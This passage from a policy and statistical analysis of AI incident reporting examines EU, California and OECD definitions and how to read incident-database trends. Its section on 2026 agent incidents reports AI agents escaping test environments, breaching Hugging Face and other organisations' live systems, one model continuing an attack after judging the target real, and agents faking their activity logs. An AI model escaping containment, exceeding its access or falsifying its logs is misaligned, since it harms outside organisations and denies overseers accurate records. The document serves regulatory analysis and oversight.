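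Official guidance does not yet fill the gap for general-purpose models. The European Commission's (2025) consultation draft covers high-risk systems but not the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has since issued a reporting template for those providers, but it covers only what to include in a report, and deciding whether a report is required is harder.

Gomez and colleagues attribute this problem only to the EU Act, but California's law seems to share it. Its fourth category requires deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and no test or number defines such an increase. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company may need an investigation to establish deception or increased risk, although reports are meant to help the government learn about these things. They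 would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or expose a security failure. "Unexpected" is vague too, but a mistaken report takes little work if the first notice can be short.

### Harm with no starting date

A later version of the study adds the problem of continuing harm. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. We can't tell from this number how many people the chatbot harmed, since many would have had these problems anyway. If chatbots do cause some of these problems, the harm has no clear beginning. California's 15-day reporting period starts when an incident is discovered, and here that could mean the first worrying conversation, the first internal estimate or the first confirmed death.

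The OECD's definition handles this better than either law because it includes a "circumstance" as well as an event. For regulation, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring how common each harm is and requiring a report when it rises above an agreed level. This needs standard categories of harm and continuous data, neither of which exists yet, so a better deadline would not solve the problem.

### How far ten cases can be trusted

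The same researchers built the framework, chose the cases and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might make some judgements differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. Disagreement could be considerable, since two experts agreed only modestly in MIT's comparison of severity ratings, described earlier.

Even if an outside panel reached the same result in all ten cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% interval), and that figure assumes the cases were a random sample. They were not, because the researchers picked several to test particular questions. The five escalations out of ten therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real incidents need an international response. Two of the five also overlap, because the influence campaign and the poisoning of training data share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

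The researchers also have no independent answer to compare their results with. When they conclude that a law misses an event, they mean that the law would not cover an event that meets their own criteria. But a state office that collects reports has a different job from a group of governments that coordinates a response, so the office need not use the group's threshold. The four problems are more persuasive than the ten verdicts because anyone can check them against the text of the laws.

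### The agent incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents are a useful further test of the definitions because the researchers could not have chosen them. In July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement that Common Dreams quotes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

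Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic found six runs in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation. All three incidents involved the same testing partner.

In a third case, which came to light later, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German developer website as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

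### What the authorities have decided

California has given the clearest answer on whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. On 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law, SB 53, was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general has announced a separate investigation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reports.

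The EU has not reached a verdict, and by mid-October the European Commission had not announced any infringement. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

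OpenAI filed an EU incident report about the German website, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed none about another security incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A company's decision to file does not settle that question. According to act legal, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company may file one even if it doubts that the law requires it.

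The OECD has not ruled on any of these events, but its online monitor labels news stories automatically, with a warning that the labels are not its official views. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the breach an incident on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's case the same label, but cites harm to property and a violation of rights or law. The second explanation is more convincing for both cases, because a website that hosts AI models is not critical infrastructure in the way a hospital or power grid is.

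### How the definitions apply

The next table applies the wording of each definition to the known facts. These are interpretations, and no authority has adopted them.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | German website |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Yes | Probably, for minor harm to property |
| OECD serious hazard | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| EU serious incident | Arguable, as serious harm to property | Arguable, as serious harm to property | Probably not |
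| California, categories 1 to 3 | No | No | No |
| California, category 4 | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable |
| Immediate escalation under Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |

Whether the Hugging Face breach fits California's fourth category is less clear than the state's answer suggests. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the breach arguably involved deception outside a test designed to elicit it, though they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to establish, but it became public after the state official had spoken.

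The condition about risk is still the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point to the limited financial harm and the lack of injuries, and note that most improvements in AI ability increase risk to some degree. But the legal test is what the event demonstrated about risk, and an escape can demonstrate a dangerous ability without doing much damage. A regulator could reasonably decide either way.

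In the EU, the dispute is mainly about whether the Act covers internal tests. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the breach was probably not reportable, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch considers it reportable. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission representative's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption also looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. OpenAI would have a stronger case for not reporting an identical breach that involved only unreleased models, though that breach might be more dangerous.

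The condition for immediate escalation is also hard to apply. OpenAI's agents clearly evaded control, whereas a configuration error had left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. A strict assessor might say that Anthropic's models had not escaped anything. But this distinction makes little difference to the organisations affected, and the AI Incident Database records that, across four runs, one model reportedly continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real.

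The databases also differ in how many events they record. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face breach and separate entries for Anthropic's cases. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for Hugging Face and one that covers all three organisations in Anthropic's cases. Under a rule like DORA's, the three cases would probably count together because they share a root cause. Even together, they would be far below California's threshold for catastrophic harm.

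### Harm done and harm that could have followed

The known harm from the agent incidents is modest compared with that in some of the ten cases. Nobody is known to have been injured, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. One of Anthropic's incidents reached 15 real systems. The deepfakes directly harmed far more people, but a larger number of images alone would not make them the same kind of incident as an attack on a power grid.

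A single severity rating cannot express both the damage an event caused and the damage it could have caused. Suppose a break-in costs $5 million to repair, but one in every 500 break-ins of that kind would spread and cause $10 billion of damage. That risk adds an average of $20 million per break-in, four times the repair cost. A database that records only the $5 million will rank the break-in below a $6 million fraud that could never have become much worse.

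Under the OECD's terms, one event can be both an incident, for the harm it did, and a serious hazard, for the harm it could have led to. The OECD's monitor gives each story only one label, which loses this distinction. For example, OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) labels a story about model escapes a hazard on the grounds that it mentions no actual harm, although the monitor had already labelled the Hugging Face breach an incident. Separate fields for known harm and the worst plausible outcome would preserve the distinction. The worst plausible outcome is a matter of judgement, and a company would have a reason to understate it, so someone outside the company should be able to revise that field.

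## Whether more recorded incidents mean more danger

An incident database can grow because AI systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because more of what goes wrong gets reported. The total combines all three:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of use × share reported

Exposure is the amount of AI use during which an incident could have happened. Suppose people ask a medical chatbot three times as many questions as they did the year before. An update halves the rate of harmful answers, but press interest doubles the share of harmful answers recorded in a database.

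| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful answers per million questions | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 |

The number of recorded incidents triples, even though each question is half as risky as before and total harm rises by only 50%. Whether the chatbot has become more dangerous depends on whether we mean the risk to each user or the total harm, and the count doesn't measure either one.

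### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures quoted by the security blog RockCyber. This 55% increase is close to the 50% annual rise that Booth (2026) reported in TIME for 2022 to 2024.

More recent figures are for entries added to the database each quarter, regardless of when the events happened. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), 108 and 109 in the next two quarters (Atherton, 2026; AI Incident Database, 2026), and 148 from May to July 2026.

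Part of that last increase came from a decision about what to research. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without them, the rise over the previous quarter would have been 22% instead of 36%. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

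A few people can considerably affect how many incidents are recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors made 84% of all submissions to the database.

The three main public sources differ in what they include:

| Source | What it includes | How it gathers entries | Size in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
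| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | People submit reports and editors review them | Entry numbers up to 1828 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | A language model classifies them | 1,600 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | Software groups and labels news articles | About 18,100 |

The OECD's total is about ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two hazard entries dated 12 September 2026 for the same call by AI executives to slow development. It also lists a report that Chinese AI projects depend on restricted Nvidia chips, though that dependence had harmed nobody.

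Duplicate entries can also inflate the count. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

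Both databases still miss most harm. An event has to pass through six stages to enter one: someone detects the harm, recognises AI's role, records it and reports it, and then the database has to find the report and accept it as within scope. If 70% of events pass each stage, the database captures 12% of them. If that rate rises to 80%, it captures 26%, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm. Sudden, dramatic events reported in English are the most likely to be included, while slow and widespread harm often goes undetected.

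### Severity and shares

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database, but it can't independently confirm that database's trend because it uses the same incidents. It places 3% of them in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" tier and 35% in its "high-risk" tier. These tiers describe systems rather than harm, so a trivial error by a recruitment tool can count as high-risk while a death involving an ordinary chatbot does not. The tracker's separate harm ratings are more relevant, but MIT's two experts agreed so little on severity that the ratings are a weak basis for a trend.

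A type of failure can also make up a smaller share of incidents even as the number of incidents grows. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and manipulation rose. If one type of failure goes from 30 incidents out of 100 to 60 out of 300, its share falls from 30% to 20% although the number has doubled.

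The OECD's observation that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news has the same weakness. The share adjusts for growing press interest in AI, but the number of news articles is a poor measure of exposure. A wave of product launches would generate more AI news and lower the share, even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing their growth:

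change in risk per use = growth in harm ÷ growth in exposure

They start with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. If none exists, they combine partial sources, and if those are inadequate, they ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate when the range spans more than a factor of 100.

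Incident databases supply a minimum for harm. A language model checks whether each entry matches both the people at risk and the harmful event, then estimates how many instances the entry contains. The two trends together give one of four classifications:

| | Risk per use falls | Risk per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure grows | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinks | Receding | Concentrating |

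The medical chatbot above would be "mitigating", even though its total harm rose. The classification says nothing about how large the harm is.

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. For example, an estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and classifies each result, unless the change is too small (less than about 5%).

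This approach works best when reporting biases are stable. If a database records 5% of events in both years, the trend is correct even though the counts are far too low. In the medical example, the share of events reported doubled, so the bias would not cancel out.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

The researchers' main case concerns conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

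There is no public count of such conversations, so the researchers estimated exposure from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users in the US. They arrived at about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and the researchers applied that percentage to all chatbots throughout both years.

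To measure harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with undesirable responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with undesirable responses | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

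The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but the risk per conversation fell by 44%, so the case is "mitigating". With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method assigns a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

The 58.6% weight is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. On the same inputs, risk per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulated results and rises in about 14%. The method then moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain.

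The simulation may also exaggerate the uncertainty, because it draws harm and exposure independently. The researchers calculated both from the same user numbers, so an error in those numbers would largely cancel when one is divided by the other.

The totals are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so a 60% failure rate probably overstates how often ordinary ones fail. ChatGPT also stands in for every other chatbot, although its share of users fell from around 80% to 60%. Role-playing services popular with teenagers may have improved less, which an average would hide.

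Comparing whole years hides when the risk changed. Based on the researchers' inputs, risk per conversation did not fall until August 2025, so growing use alone drove the rise in harm until then. By December 2025, there were seven times as many users as in January 2024, but slightly fewer bad responses per week. Comparing the first halves of 2024 and 2025 would therefore show no improvement in risk per conversation, while comparing January 2024 with December 2025 would show a large one.

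The evidence on robotaxis is firmer because US companies have to report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. Deliberate attacks are much harder to assess because attackers don't report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams.

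### Acting on an abnormal change

Some continuing harms have no single event to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring these harms against a tolerated level, as banks do with fraud losses. A company would have to report an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution.

The roughly 500,000 people a week in OpenAI's disclosure about psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking are about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Suppose a service has 700 million weekly users, so that 0.07% is 490,000 people. Three changes could matter:

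- The rate rises to 0.09%, which adds 140,000 people.
- The rate stays the same, but twice as many of these users need hospital treatment.
- The total stays the same, but the share who are under 18 rises from 10% to 30%, or from 49,000 to 147,000.

A system that tracked only the rate would miss the second and third, as well as growth in use. At 1 billion users, an unchanged rate of 0.07% is 700,000 people.

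Tolerances should not be set until companies use the same categories of harm and monitor them continuously. Otherwise, each developer sets its own baseline and no one examines it.

The published figures show why the categories have to be defined first. The 0.07% is supposed to include suicidal thinking, yet Mengesha and colleagues quote 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent alone, from the same OpenAI publication. A category cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the lower figure probably covers only psychosis and mania. Anthropic measured "disempowerment potential", which partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories, in 1.5 million conversations. A company could also cause a false alarm by improving its detection. If a new detector finds 20% more cases, the measured rate rises from 0.07% to 0.084% with no change among users.

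### When the baseline is already too high

An alarm that responds only to change will miss a rate that is high but steady. If 490,000 people a week show signs of a crisis when monitoring begins, the alarm won't go off if the number stays the same. A moving baseline can make this worse, as it did with capability trends. If the alarm goes off only when the rate is 20% above the previous year's, the rate can rise by 10% a year, from 0.07% to 0.18% in ten years, without setting it off.

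The obvious remedy is to set a fixed limit alongside the alarm for change. The Bank of England's rules, which Gomez and colleagues also cite, are closer to this, requiring firms to state the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, however common disruptions have been. The researchers' proposal leaves room for such a limit because it includes "threshold crossings" as well as sudden and sustained increases.

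Deciding what to limit is harder. Whether a company stayed under a cap on the 490,000 would partly depend on the population's mental health, since many of these people would have been unwell anyway. A limit on the share of dangerous responses would be fairer, because the company controls those responses. Regulators would still need to watch the total, since even a low share can mean many harmful conversations on a popular service.

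### No catastrophe in four years

Monitoring rates is little help with events so rare that none has happened. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

chance of none = e^(−rate × T)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Four years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone. To show with the same confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a century, we would need 300 years without one. One catastrophe in four years would raise the bound only to about 1.2 a year, so the rate would still be very uncertain after the first event.

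The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose use doubles every year and the risk per use stays the same. The four years then contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of use, or 15 in total, and the next year will contain 16. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 catastrophes per unit, or 3.2 in the coming year. That is more than four times the 0.75 we get by counting years.

New models weaken the inference further. If a company has just released the first model that can attack a power grid without help, four safe years with weaker models are little evidence that it is safe. If that model has been in use for three months without a catastrophe, its own record gives an upper bound of 12 catastrophes a year. The bound is this high because three months without a disaster are almost no evidence of safety, and it is not a forecast. Better safeguards would lower the risk, but evaluators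 would have to show that with tests and data on near misses.

Catastrophes may not be independent either. If millions of copies of one model share a flaw, a long period without a catastrophe could end with several in the same week.

### When one event carries most of the harm

Average severity is a poor measure of danger when a few events account for most of the harm. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The long-run average is about $1 million, but a year with 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no billion-dollar event. The average for that year would be $10,000, and incidents would appear to have become 99% less severe. The median would be $10,000 in almost any year, so it would not reflect the billion-dollar events.

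Real databases also count severe and minor incidents equally. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database had one entry for a Taiwanese scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people and another for an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

In the self-harm case, the language model estimated 2 instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two of the 12 matching entries for 2025, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas. Half of the 12 entries described individual cases. The average per entry rose from 1 to more than 800, but this rise came from the two broad reports and does not show that a typical case became worse. The researchers' own tool is supposed to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had only two.

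Reports would make such cases visible by giving the number of incidents at each severity level, the largest single event, and the total harm with and without that event. If removing one event reverses the trend, investigators should examine that event before drawing conclusions about the rest.
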